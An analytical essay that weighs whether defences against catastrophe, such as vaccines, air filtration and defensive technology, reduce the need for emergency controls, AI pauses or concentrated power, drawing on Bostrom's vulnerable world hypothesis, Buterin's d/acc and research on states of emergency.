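# Does protection against catastrophe reduce pressure for pauses, lockdowns and concentrated power?

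## What does the claim say, and what would make it true?

Some technologies and natural hazards could kill very large numbers of people. Societies can defend themselves with vaccines, air filters or secure software, or they can impose restraints, such as halting the technology, confining people to their homes or giving sweeping authority to a government or agency. Several writers on pandemics and artificial intelligence hold that better defence reduces the pressure for restraint. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has built a programme of defensive technology partly on that idea. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the opposing worry in his "vulnerable world hypothesis", that some level of technology will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless policing and global governance become far stronger. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government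 Intervention?*, published in May 2026, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan present the claim as a choice. They argue that governments can invest heavily in resilience to AI misuse or "be forced to take extraordinary actions" that cost more and work less well.

Suppose a new respiratory virus reaches two cities. The first has filtered air in its schools, offices and trains, cheap tests in every pharmacy, and a vaccine platform (a production method that manufacturers can adapt once they know a virus's genetic sequence). The second has none of these, so it can slow the virus only by keeping people apart. Somebody there must have the power to close schools and forbid gatherings, and must keep using it until the wave passes. In the first city, each infected person infects fewer others even before anybody issues an order. Officials there may still close some places, but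 they have other measures to try first.

In early 2020 most of the world was much closer to the undefended city. Governments had no vaccine or effective treatment, so they fell back on rules about movement, privacy and assembly (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023, *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*). *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, 2024) modelled the effect of one part of the defended city, a vaccination campaign starting on 20 April 2020, 232 days earlier than the real one. It estimated 8.33 million fewer deaths by the end of 2021 if every country had kept its restrictions the same. If countries had lifted restrictions over two months after reaching a vaccination target, the estimate is 5.76 million fewer deaths and 12,600 fewer days of restrictions, or about 70 per country.

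Governments could have used the early vaccine to save more lives or to ease restrictions, and the two uses differ by roughly 2.6 million deaths. We can't tell from epidemiology alone which a government would have chosen. Barnsley and colleagues note that countries expecting a vaccine soon might even have imposed stricter rules while they waited.

### Terms

Protection, or defence, means any measure that makes a catastrophe less likely or less harmful. Residual risk is the risk that remains despite existing protection. A pause is a deliberate halt or slowdown in developing a technology. Emergency controls are temporary restrictions, such as lockdowns, curfews or forced shutdowns, that a government imposes in a crisis. Concentrated power is authority or capability that a few people or bodies hold and others cannot effectively check.

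Policy writers often prefer the phrase "societal resilience". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability of societal systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Its examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, offline backups, stockpiles of antibiotics, contact tracing and quarantines. Like quarantines, lockdowns make an epidemic less harmful, so under a broad enough definition they count as protection, and the claim that protection reduces the need for lockdowns is partly confused. The claim is only interesting for protection that doesn't work by ordering people to stop what they are doing.

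### Three versions of the claim

The claim that protection reduces the pressure for control could mean that control becomes unnecessary, that people stop asking for it, or that the disasters that prompt it never happen. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another.

Take necessity first, which can go by the name of the need claim. Suppose a hazard would do expected harm $H$, protection removes a share $p$ of it, and some control would remove a share $k$ of whatever is left. If the control costs $C$, counting lost liberty as well as money, it is worth imposing only when

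$$k(1-p)H > C.$$

Imperfect protection is therefore enough if it brings the left-hand side below $C$. But $H$ can also change. If protection stops 90% of the harm and new technology then makes the hazard twenty times larger, the remaining risk is twice the original, unprotected harm. This is why so much of the argument depends on the offence–defence balance, meaning how hard it is to cause harm compared with preventing it.

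The test of the need claim is how much further harm a control would prevent once protection is in place. An Italian study, *Modeling vaccination rollouts, SARS-CoV-2 variants and the requirement for non-pharmaceutical interventions*, projected deaths from April 2021 to January 2022. Without vaccines, moving from weak to tight restrictions cut projected deaths from 298,000 to 30,000, a difference of 268,000. With a fast vaccine rollout, the same move cut them from 51,000 to 18,000, a difference of 33,000. Vaccination therefore reduced the number of deaths that tight restrictions could prevent by nearly nine-tenths, but not to zero, and the researchers concluded that Italy should keep restrictions during the first phase of the vaccination campaign.

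A study of India's 2021 wave suggests a smaller substitution, in which mild measures replace harsh ones but some control remains. According to the model in *Lessons from SARS-CoV-2 in India*, moderate public-health measures, begun early and kept up, could have avoided about 91% of the deaths between February and June without a lockdown. The uncertainty interval is 42% to 100%, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

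The demand claim is about what the public asks for and what officials feel they must do. In a simple model from Alsan and colleagues, person $i$ gives up liberty $j$ when the risk they perceive, $R_i$, exceeds a threshold $c_{ij}$, which varies by person and by liberty. Their respondents were less willing to give up privacy than press freedom. If perceived risk falls, fewer people give up liberties.

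They tested the link between worry and willingness in two ways, using about 550,000 survey responses from 15 countries. First, they used changes in regional Covid-19 death rates as a source of worry that respondents had not chosen. Each standard deviation of extra worry about health raised willingness to sacrifice one's own rights by 10.5 percentage points. Second, they ran an experiment in which a random half of respondents saw material on overwhelmed hospitals and on how distancing slows an epidemic. The worry this produced raised willingness by 16 points. It also made people 22 points more willing to download a contact-tracing app, which suggests that they meant their answers.

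That is good evidence that fear produces demand for control, but weaker evidence that protection removes it. The experiment made people more afraid, but didn't test whether protection such as a vaccine or an air filter would reduce their demand for control. The material also taught respondents that distancing works, which could have changed their minds without frightening them, though the death-rate results do not have that problem. A better test would compare similar populations facing the same hazard with different levels of protection. If the well-protected populations wanted just as much control, perhaps because of party loyalty or news coverage, that would cast serious doubt on the demand claim.

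The disaster claim is about history more than opinion. Power expands during catastrophes, so preventing a catastrophe also prevents the expansion that would have come with it. Some campaigners already plan around this pattern. The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) calls for AI legislation that is "ready to pass the moment the political window opens", whether a cyberattack or a bioweapon opens it. Such a law might be excellent, but it would still have passed because of the disaster.

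The disaster claim is more likely to be true if lasting growth in executive power tends to follow disasters, and if better-defended places have seen less of that growth. It is less likely to be true if executive power grew as much in years without disasters, or if governments gained it while preparing for disasters. But the evidence is lopsided, because historians have little to study when a disaster never happens.

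### From hazard to power

These claims fit on one causal chain. **Protection** against a **hazard** leaves a **residual risk**. People form a **perceived risk**, which feeds a **demand for control**. Governments respond with **powers granted**, some of which become **powers kept**. The need claim goes only as far as residual risk. The demand claim adds perceived risk and demand for control. The disaster claim extends to powers kept, though it can skip public opinion if officials act before anyone asks them to.

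The chain can fail early because protective measures may not work. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI risks. Defensive research can also help attackers. For example, if engineers use a tool to find and patch software flaws, criminals can use it to find the same flaws.

Perceived risk can then be higher or lower than residual risk. People judge hazards partly by how dreadful they seem, so a rare, horrifying danger can frighten them more than a common one. Successful protection can also lead people to underestimate the risk that remains. Willingness to be vaccinated fell in Australia during 2020, and *Willingness to Vaccinate against COVID-19 Declines in Australia, Except in Lockdown Areas* says this was probably because the country had controlled the virus so well that it seemed remote. The study did not measure perceived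 risk, so this explanation is a reasonable guess. If it is right, successful protection can weaken support for further protection.

Demand for coercive measures doesn't simply follow danger, either. *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism* reports on a panel of 2,653 Germans who answered the same questions in spring and autumn 2020. Infections had risen by the second round, yet the share who fully supported enforced vaccination had dropped from 44% to 28%. Support for voluntary vaccination hardly changed, so people had turned against the compulsion rather than the vaccination. *The effect of risk framing on support for restrictive government policy* gives Gallup International figures that show a smaller decline worldwide, with the share willing to sacrifice some rights falling from 75% to 70% between March and December 2020.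 In Russia it fell from 60% to 39%.

A society may therefore need restrictions that its citizens will not tolerate, or demand restrictions that it does not need. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, fears something like the second case. Futurism's *In Excelsis AI* quotes his warning that overreaction to AI-driven terrorism could lead to "an autocratic surveillance state". New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI* argues that fear of superintelligence could push democracies towards emergency powers even if superintelligence never arrives. Protection could ease that fear only by reassuring people about a danger that was never there, and a visible programme of defences might alarm them instead.

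Legislatures and courts can narrow or block the powers that people demand. Kapoor and Narayanan's Knight Institute essay describes a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet, but the version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. Powers also differ in how extraordinary they are. The same essay gives three marks of an extraordinary power: it restricts activity before any harm has appeared, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration. A power with all three marks needs far more justification than a power with one.

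Officials may resort to such powers even where better protection is available. Resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan think American government is bad at all of that. An executive order takes only one signature. If they are right, demand for control depends on both how large the risk is and how easy control is to impose, and a country can end up with extraordinary measures because it failed to build resilience.

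The "ratchet effect" would operate at the last step, when a government keeps the powers it was granted. It is the tendency of state power that grew in a crisis not to shrink fully afterwards. This tendency has exceptions. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some, but court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions. Bombings after the invention of dynamite, by contrast, helped to expand the FBI's surveillance apparatus. Both examples come from the Knight Institute essay, and two are too few to establish which outcome is more common.

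### Pauses, lockdowns and power can come apart

Pauses, emergency controls and concentrated power are different kinds of thing, and the first two don't always lead to the third. If every country and company that could build a dangerous technology agrees to stop, none gains a lead over the others, and power may end up more dispersed than it would have been in a race. A pause that exempts a few licensed developers would concentrate power, and even a universal pause needs inspectors, who must answer to some authority. A lockdown can severely restrict daily life for a month without changing the balance of power, provided that it ends and a parliament can end it.

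Defence can also concentrate power without a pause or lockdown. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) examines a scenario in which the US government, increasingly aware of AI's importance to national security, centralises the development of artificial general intelligence in a single project under its direct control. Work continues, perhaps faster, and citizens live as before, but one government now holds a capability that few others could check. Anyone who counted only pauses and lockdowns would rate this as a low-control outcome. Anyone who claims that protection "reduces pressure" therefore has to specify what the pressure is for, because the same defence programme could make a lockdown less likely and a powerful central agency more likely.

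Less pressure is not always an improvement, either. Some restraint may be warranted, and if perceived risk falls faster than residual risk, people will stop asking for restraint they still need. The same worry underlies the advice in *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It warns that even the strongest safeguards leave some threats, and that preparing for these should reinforce the governance of advanced AI, not replace it. Krueger (2026) goes further in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, arguing that other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. This is hard to dispute for recovery measures, since backups and stockpiles are useless without survivors, but it is a weaker objection to measures that prevent the catastrophe.

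Restraint can also make protection possible. Although Kapoor and Narayanan dislike extraordinary intervention, they accept that voluntary testing of AI models before release could give defenders more time to prepare, if governments did the testing well. They expect any restriction on access to give defenders a few months at most, so its value depends on how much defensive work they do in that time.

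## Why might a world with strong defences need less central control?

Some technologies might be so destructive and so easy to use that no ordinary government could keep them from the few people who want to kill millions. If one of these arrived and nothing protected people from it, the case for drastic control would be very hard to resist. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom works out what a society might have to do in that position. Anyone who proposes a programme of defence has to answer his argument, including Buterin, whose programme is called "d/acc" (the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential, and "acc" for acceleration).

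### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes to luck, and he points out that we have no way of putting a ball back once it has been drawn.

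Bostrom's main example is a nuclear bomb in a world with slightly different physics. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could hardly persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. A government could close the physics departments, but the dismissed physicists would try to work out the reason. It could also confiscate glass and batteries, though some people would hide theirs. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, attackers destroy many cities, the survivors give up glass and electricity, and the authorities might shoot people on the spot for owning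 banned materials.

The hypothesis, which generalises from this story, is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, "unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is Bostrom's name for the present world order, which he says has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when states see vital interests at stake. And human motives vary so widely that a few people, "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly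 harmed them.

He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- Type 1: mass destruction becomes too easy for individuals or small groups. Ease and harm both matter. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions, a single success would be enough.
- Type 2a: powerful actors, usually states, acquire an incentive to cause devastation. Had missile submarines been easy to track during the Cold War, whichever superpower struck first might have come through relatively unscathed, and mutual fear could have started the war.
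- Type 2b: a great many people have an incentive to do slight damage that adds up to devastation, as they would if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is.
- Type 0: a technology carries a hidden risk, and well-meaning people set off the disaster by accident. American scientists expected their 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test to yield 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing. Bostrom thinks it lucky that they made this mistake and not one about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

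### The freedom tag

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restrict technological development, change people's motives, make preventive policing extremely effective, or establish effective global governance. He expects little from the first two. Halting all invention would itself be a catastrophe, though it can make sense to forgo particularly dangerous lines of research. Changing people's motives may not work because one remaining attacker may be enough to cause devastation.

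Bostrom therefore turns to policing and global governance. Policing mainly addresses Type 1 vulnerabilities, where individuals or small groups could cause mass destruction. Governance mainly addresses Type 2a, where powerful actors such as states could cause it and have incentives to do so. Some dangers need both. If one person with a pathogen could kill billions, a country that refused to monitor its own citizens would put everyone else at risk.

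To show what policing might involve, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. The names are deliberately Orwellian. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

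False accusations may be a bigger problem than the expense. If the software wrongly flagged one person in a million each year, it would flag about 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. If there were 100 real plotters, that would be 80 innocent people for each guilty one. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, people would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter.

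He doubts that we could wait for a black ball to appear before building the system, because construction would take years and the warning might come only days or hours ahead. A government could build the apparatus early and leave it mostly switched off, but he admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", with the risk that someone later switches it on. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic.

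Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true. He argues that it gives us a reason to want stronger surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of the reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. He leaves open whether this reason outweighs the objections, which he discusses only briefly because he considers them well known. His practical suggestions are much milder: background checks in some laboratories, better tracking of dangerous materials, outbreak monitoring and improved air filters.

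Several of those are defences, and they follow from differential technological development, a principle Bostrom proposed in 2002. It calls for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This can help even if people will eventually invent everything possible, because it is much better to have the vaccine before the pathogen. But where destruction keeps its advantage however far technology advances, developing defences first only delays the danger. Bostrom therefore thinks defences offer partial protection, and that only deep changes in policing and governance could protect civilisation in general.

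### Buterin's reply

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) argues that a world that favours defence is safer and makes open, freedom-respecting government easier to sustain. If the internet is secure, governments have less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers. If vaccines arrive quickly, they have less reason to go after superspreaders. He grants that this approach doesn't work everywhere, since nobody wants to wear body armour all the time.

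Buterin (2025) makes the converse argument in *d/acc: one year later*. Where attack is easy, he expects a constant risk that either catastrophe strikes or someone posing as a protector takes power permanently. He doesn't spell out the steps, but presumably people who cannot protect themselves have good reason to obey someone who can, and while the danger persists, the protector never has to give the power back. This is why Buterin thinks it isn't enough to distribute powerful technology widely, since without defence, power may stay dispersed only until a strong protector emerges.

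He also argues that central authorities are often the source of the danger. His examples from Covid-19 are virus research funded by major governments, which may have caused the pandemic, and the World Health Organization's long failure to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. The second is the better example, because when a central body makes a mistake, everyone who follows its guidance repeats it.

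Many people seem to share his distrust. In the 2023 essay, Buterin describes polls asking whether a technology too dangerous to release freely should be given to a monopolist or delayed ten years. Across three platforms and three possible monopolists, respondents overwhelmingly chose the delay. But Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that people who follow the founder of a cryptocurrency network are unusually likely to dislike central authority.

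None of this refutes Bostrom, because he could accept that free government does better where defence is easy and still ask what happens if defence against some technology is impossible.

### Mountains, steppes and castles

Buterin's historical evidence is mostly about geography. In Switzerland, the cantons hold a great deal of power and referendums settle major questions. *My techno-optimism* credits this partly to the mountains, which help a country governed this way survive. Zomia, an upland region of Asia that the political scientist James C. Scott made famous, sheltered peoples who lived largely without states. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin contrasts these places with the Mongolian steppe, where he thinks open ground produced a "conquer or be conquered" mentality. He also borrows the historian Sarah Paine's idea that sea powers, protected by water, tend to be more open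 than land powers.

A few hand-picked places can't establish a rule, and others break it. Japan is a chain of islands, yet the Tokugawa shoguns kept it largely closed and firmly under their control for more than two centuries. North Korea is mountainous and also tightly controlled. Switzerland's mountains did not stop France from invading in 1798 and imposing a centralised republic. A proper test would compare many defensible and exposed societies, including ones not regarded as utopias.

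Castles fit the theory less well. They were excellent defences that let a lord hold out against his king, which dispersed power across the kingdom, but they also let him dominate the villagers outside the walls. Buterin knows this, and says he wants defence like that of Switzerland or Zomia, where mountains shelter everyone who lives behind them, and not like that of feudal lords. That preference is sensible, but it changes the claim, because whether defence makes people free then depends on who controls it and whom it keeps out.

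The examples are also about armies. Mountains can stop an invading army, but they don't protect against a small group with a pathogen, which is the danger behind the freedom tag. We might learn from Swiss history whether secure countries govern themselves more freely, but not how much policing a good vaccine would replace.

### How much policing can defence replace?

A simple model helps here. Suppose that people make $N$ attempts at mass destruction each year. Defences stop a share $d$ of them, policing stops a share $q$, and society will tolerate $T$ successes a year. It then needs

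$$N(1-d)(1-q)\le T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q\ge 1-\frac{T}{N(1-d)}.$$

Let $N$ be 100 and $T$ be 0.001, or one success in a thousand years. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

| Defences stop | Successes a year without policing | Policing must stop | Police may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 99.999% | 1 attempt in 100,000 |
| 99% | 1 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 90% | 1 in 10 |
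| 99.999% | 0.001 | 0% | all of them |

Without defences, the police have so little room for error that something like the freedom tag starts to look necessary. If defences were 99.99% effective, detectives working from tips and warrants might be good enough. The d/acc argument is at its strongest here, because defence can make total surveillance unnecessary without being perfect.

In the second row, however, the police would still have to catch 999 of every 1,000 plotters, even with defences that stop 99% of attempts. Most of the gain in liberty comes late, when the defences are already very good. A society could spend heavily on protection for years and find that the remaining risk still seemed to justify intrusive policing.

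Buterin's pandemic example has the same feature. He asked 80,000 Hours to imagine a plague in which each infected person infects 18 others, and suggested that filtered air might cut this to nine or fewer. The outbreak shrinks only if each case leads to fewer than one new case on average. Without filters, other measures would have to prevent about 94% of infections to achieve this. If filters halved the spread, the other measures would still have to prevent about 89% of the remaining infections. Vaccines and tests might manage that, but if they weren't ready, quarantines and lockdowns would have to prevent those infections instead.

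Bostrom's estimate of the effect of changing people's motives leads to a similar result. He thinks that halving the number of would-be destroyers would reduce Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because we have little idea whether a given technology would require one of them or thousands. If the required number is equally likely to fall in any of $m$ orders of magnitude, cutting the number of attackers by a factor of $f$ removes a share $\log_{10}(f)/m$ of the risk. His figures imply that $m$ is between three and six. On the same assumption, defences that stopped 99% of attempts would remove between one-third and two-thirds of the risk.

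One of the model's two large assumptions is that the layers fail independently, so that an attacker who evades the police is no more likely than any other to beat the defences. But a skilled attacker may do both. In the third row, defences are 99.99% effective and policing is 90% effective. If every attack that could beat the defences also evaded the police, there would be 0.01 successes a year, or one a century, which is ten times the tolerated rate.

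The other assumption is that attackers don't adapt. Someone who knows which pathogens the vaccines cover will choose a different one. If that made the defences 99% effective instead of 99.99%, while policing stayed at 90%, an attack would succeed about once a decade. Adaptation can also help the defender, because some attackers will give up when they see they are likely to fail, though the apocalyptic residual may be harder to discourage.

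Policing could even increase the number of attempts. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that oppressive surveillance may radicalise people and so enlarge the apocalyptic residual. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is not evidence of how often this happens. But if a government raised the share of attempts it stopped from 90% to 95%, and doubled the number of attempts by doing so, just as many would succeed as before.

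Finally, the model counts only whether an attack succeeds, but many defences work by reducing the harm a successful attack does. If better hospitals and faster vaccines could cut the potential death toll from a billion to a few thousand, society might tolerate a higher $T$. Raising $T$ from 0.001 to 0.1 relaxes the policing requirement in the first row from 99.999% to 99.9%, even if defences stop no more attacks.

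### Does attack or defence have the advantage?

*You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, a critique of d/acc on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the offence–defence balance as the attacker's cost divided by the defender's. It shows that this ratio depends on who is attacking whom, and for what, so the world has no single balance that good engineering could shift. For example, an invader from the plains who wants half of a mountainous country might have to spend three dollars for every dollar the defenders spend, a ratio of 3:1 that favours defence. If the invader wants the whole country, the defenders may have to spread themselves so thinly that the ratio falls to 1:1.

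If the ratio is 1:6 when the mountain country attacks the plains, multiplying 3:1 by 1:6 gives a combined balance of 1:2, which favours offence. On this measure, both countries have reason to strike first, despite the mountain country's excellent defences.

Defences can also change the plans of third parties. In the same essay's example, the plains country builds impenetrable walls. A neighbour secretly has a contagious biological weapon, which it has never used for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls make that less likely, so the neighbour can attack more safely.

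These are serious problems for defence between rival states. They matter less against a lone terrorist with a pathogen, because it is clear who the attacker is and the public's vaccines threaten nobody. The essay concedes this. The case for d/acc is therefore stronger as a defence against small groups than against states, and small groups are also the threat that Bostrom's freedom tag is meant to address.

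A broader objection is that attackers have a natural advantage. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, a post on LessWrong, points out that destroying things has always taken less effort than preserving them. That is true, but defence can still work. It is easier to burn down a house than to build one, yet most houses don't burn down, because we have fire-resistant materials, fire brigades and laws against arson. A stronger objection in the same post is that a small lead in intelligence could produce a very large lead in offensive power once technologies such as superintelligent AI arrive. Buterin himself told 80,000 Hours that if AI progress speeds up sharply, whoever is slightly ahead could keep pulling further ahead, and defences built for rivals of roughly equal strength might then fail.

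### Is there a black ball at all?

If there is no black ball, we need neither the freedom tag nor defences of 99.99%. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a post replying to Bostrom's paper when it first circulated, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. He had seen no data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs, hacking or anything else. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who argued in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 2,000 years ago, and the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. Sandberg reckons that an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon deliver about the same lethality per dollar, and that the heavier weapons need large support teams. One commenter under the post made a good objection to the cost comparison, that thieves don't pay what a weapon cost to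 build.

Hanson's challenge counts more against people who say the danger is already rising steadily than against Bostrom, who worries about a single discovery that breaks the trend. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) explains why past experience may be a poor guide. He recalls Admiral William Leahy, who knew a lot about explosives and was certain the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen then imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire. Once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could make a little oxygen and a strong spark and set the whole surface alight. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations, but the example only has to show that a world could be vulnerable for a long time without anybody suspecting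 it.

Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". He argues that if we use extreme scenarios to argue for more government, we should give equal attention to extreme scenarios that support less. This is the better of his two points, because Bostrom's paper deliberately concentrates on the first kind.

Nielsen's Friendly World Hypothesis holds the opposite, that even in the semi-anarchic condition we are extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make ruin near-inevitable. If that is right, Nielsen finds d/acc very sensible. If there are "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions for catastrophe, he considers d/acc a good start that leaves out the main long-run problem of how to avoid discovering them. He suspects that ignorance is the only sensible way to govern such recipes. Ćirković, by contrast, wants a map of possible technologies so that researchers can steer around the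 dangerous ones. Attackers could use the same map to find them.

One of Nielsen's observations supports Buterin's argument, though. Whether a recipe is ruinous depends on the surroundings as well as on the laws of physics. For instance, a pathogen's ability to cause a pandemic depends on how well people's immune systems can respond to it. Vaccines and clean air might therefore make a ruinous recipe less destructive, so we could partly determine whether we live in a friendly world.

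Nielsen also asks whether anyone could design surveillance that suppresses catastrophic risks and still guarantees liberties at least as good as today's. He offers only a sketch. If such surveillance could work, strict policing would restrict liberty less, and there would be less need to replace it with defence.

### Which vulnerabilities can defence reach?

Defence helps most against Type 1 vulnerabilities, though how much depends on the technology. Vaccines and filters work against many pathogens, but Bostrom notes that there may be no technology that protects against nuclear bombs that are easy to make. He describes a vulnerability as starting when somebody makes the dangerous discovery and ending when protection becomes affordable. Developing defences faster shortens that period, which also shortens the time during which a government could claim to need extraordinary powers.

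For Type 2b vulnerabilities, useful technologies make the harmful choice less attractive. Bostrom guesses that a private gain of less than 1% of income might tempt half the world's population into an action that would devastate civilisation if that many people took it. Cheap clean energy reduces the gain from burning fossil fuels without any policing. Where the damaging option stays cheaper, someone still has to tax or forbid it.

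Relying on defensive technology is riskier in Type 2a, where the danger comes from governments. Submarines that an enemy could not find made a nuclear first strike less attractive, and strategists credit them with helping to stabilise the Cold War. Hardened missile silos also protect a country's weapons, but enough of them could give it the means to strike first. Nielsen points out that many nuclear states describe their weapons as defensive, so we can learn little from that label. Freedom tags wouldn't help against governments either. Bostrom instead proposes global governance strong enough to restrain them.

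Neither defence nor policing can do much about Type 0 vulnerabilities, because nobody intends harm and nobody knows what to guard against. Bostrom's clearest example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. The only protection is caution before the experiment, and every laboratory capable of running it would have to be equally cautious.

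## Do disasters and emergencies concentrate power?

Buterin expects people who cannot defend themselves to hand power to a protector, who then keeps it. Most constitutions let governments take extra powers in a crisis, so past emergencies provide many rough tests of this prediction. Preventing disasters could do a lot to keep power dispersed if governments usually keep those powers after the danger has passed, but it does little if the powers usually lapse.

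### How a state of emergency works

A state of emergency is a legal status that gives the executive extra powers for a limited time. About nine in ten constitutions provide for one, and at least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2019, according to *State of Emergency*, a book by the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt.

Some constitutional rules on emergencies set out who may declare one, who else must agree, and which events justify it. Others set out the powers the executive gains, which may include dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the press. Bjørnskov and Voigt score each constitution on both, and the scores vary widely. Some American state governors gain substantial powers in an emergency, while the Texan constitution grants none. International law also limits emergency powers. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights,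 a 1966 United Nations treaty, governments may suspend some rights only as far as the crisis strictly requires, and may never suspend the ban on torture.

Temporary powers can outlast a crisis in several ways. A government can keep renewing them. France declared an emergency on the night of the Paris attacks in November 2015, and its parliament extended it six times, until November 2017. Parliament can also copy the powers into ordinary law. Just before the emergency ended, France's parliament passed a law containing versions of several police powers. These were due to expire at the end of 2020, but parliament extended them and then made them permanent in July 2021. Leaders can also use an emergency to change the constitution. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, declared an emergency after a failed coup in July 2016. While it was in force, a referendum replaced the parliamentary system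 with a presidential one, so parliament did not regain its former position when the emergency ended in 2018.

Some governments break the law when they declare or use emergency powers. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 declarations and identified 115, or about 13%, as unlawful. An emergency counts as unconstitutional if the government ignores the rules for declaring it, exceeds the powers it grants, or continues it past the maximum term. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to do this. Surprisingly, emergencies were also more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve them. Perhaps leaders who expect the chamber to refuse don't ask, in which case requiring its approval makes some emergencies unlawful without preventing them.

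A lawful emergency can do great damage if the law gives the executive enough power, so the other 87% may also be harmful. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that countries take longer to return to their previous condition when the executive had more to gain from declaring an emergency.

### The ratchet effect

The best-known account of why crisis powers persist is *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), by the American economic historian Robert Higgs. Higgs argues that a crisis makes the public demand that the government act. Officials take on new tasks and powers, and they often prefer conscription, rationing or price controls to higher taxes because the burden is harder for people to see. Most of the new powers end with the crisis. Some remain because agencies and the businesses that profit from these powers defend them, and because courts have already ruled them legal.

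Higgs puts most weight on a change in opinion. After people have lived with a government power for a few years, more of them consider it normal, so in the next crisis government power starts from a higher level and its expansion meets less resistance. In *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs credits the core of this idea to the sociologist William Graham Sumner, who wrote a century earlier that a social experiment "enters into the life of the society" and can never be removed.

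Powers granted for one emergency can be used in another. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control finance during the First World War. In March 1933, with the country at peace, President Franklin Roosevelt relied on it to close every bank in the United States. By then, few people objected to using it.

In Higgs's account, a crisis produces lasting growth in government only where people already half believe that government should step in. During the severe depression of the 1890s, President Grover Cleveland's administration largely refused to take charge of the economy, because Cleveland and many voters thought that was not the government's job.

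Public spending offers mixed support for the theory. American federal spending was just under 10% of national output in 1940, rose above 40% during the Second World War, and was back to about 11% by 1948, so roughly 95% of the wartime growth had disappeared within three years of the war's end. Higgs would answer that spending is a poor measure of the government's scope and power. The war left the government able to raise money on a larger scale than before. About 4 million Americans owed income tax in 1939 and more than 40 million did by 1945, and employers have withheld the tax from wages ever since.

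The first of three main criticisms is that governments also grow in good times. Congress created Medicare and Medicaid in 1965, during a boom, and Sweden built one of the world's largest welfare states after staying out of both world wars. By conventional measures, the American government was three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900, according to the Independent Institute, which publishes Higgs's work. Rising incomes and ageing populations could explain much of that growth without any crisis.

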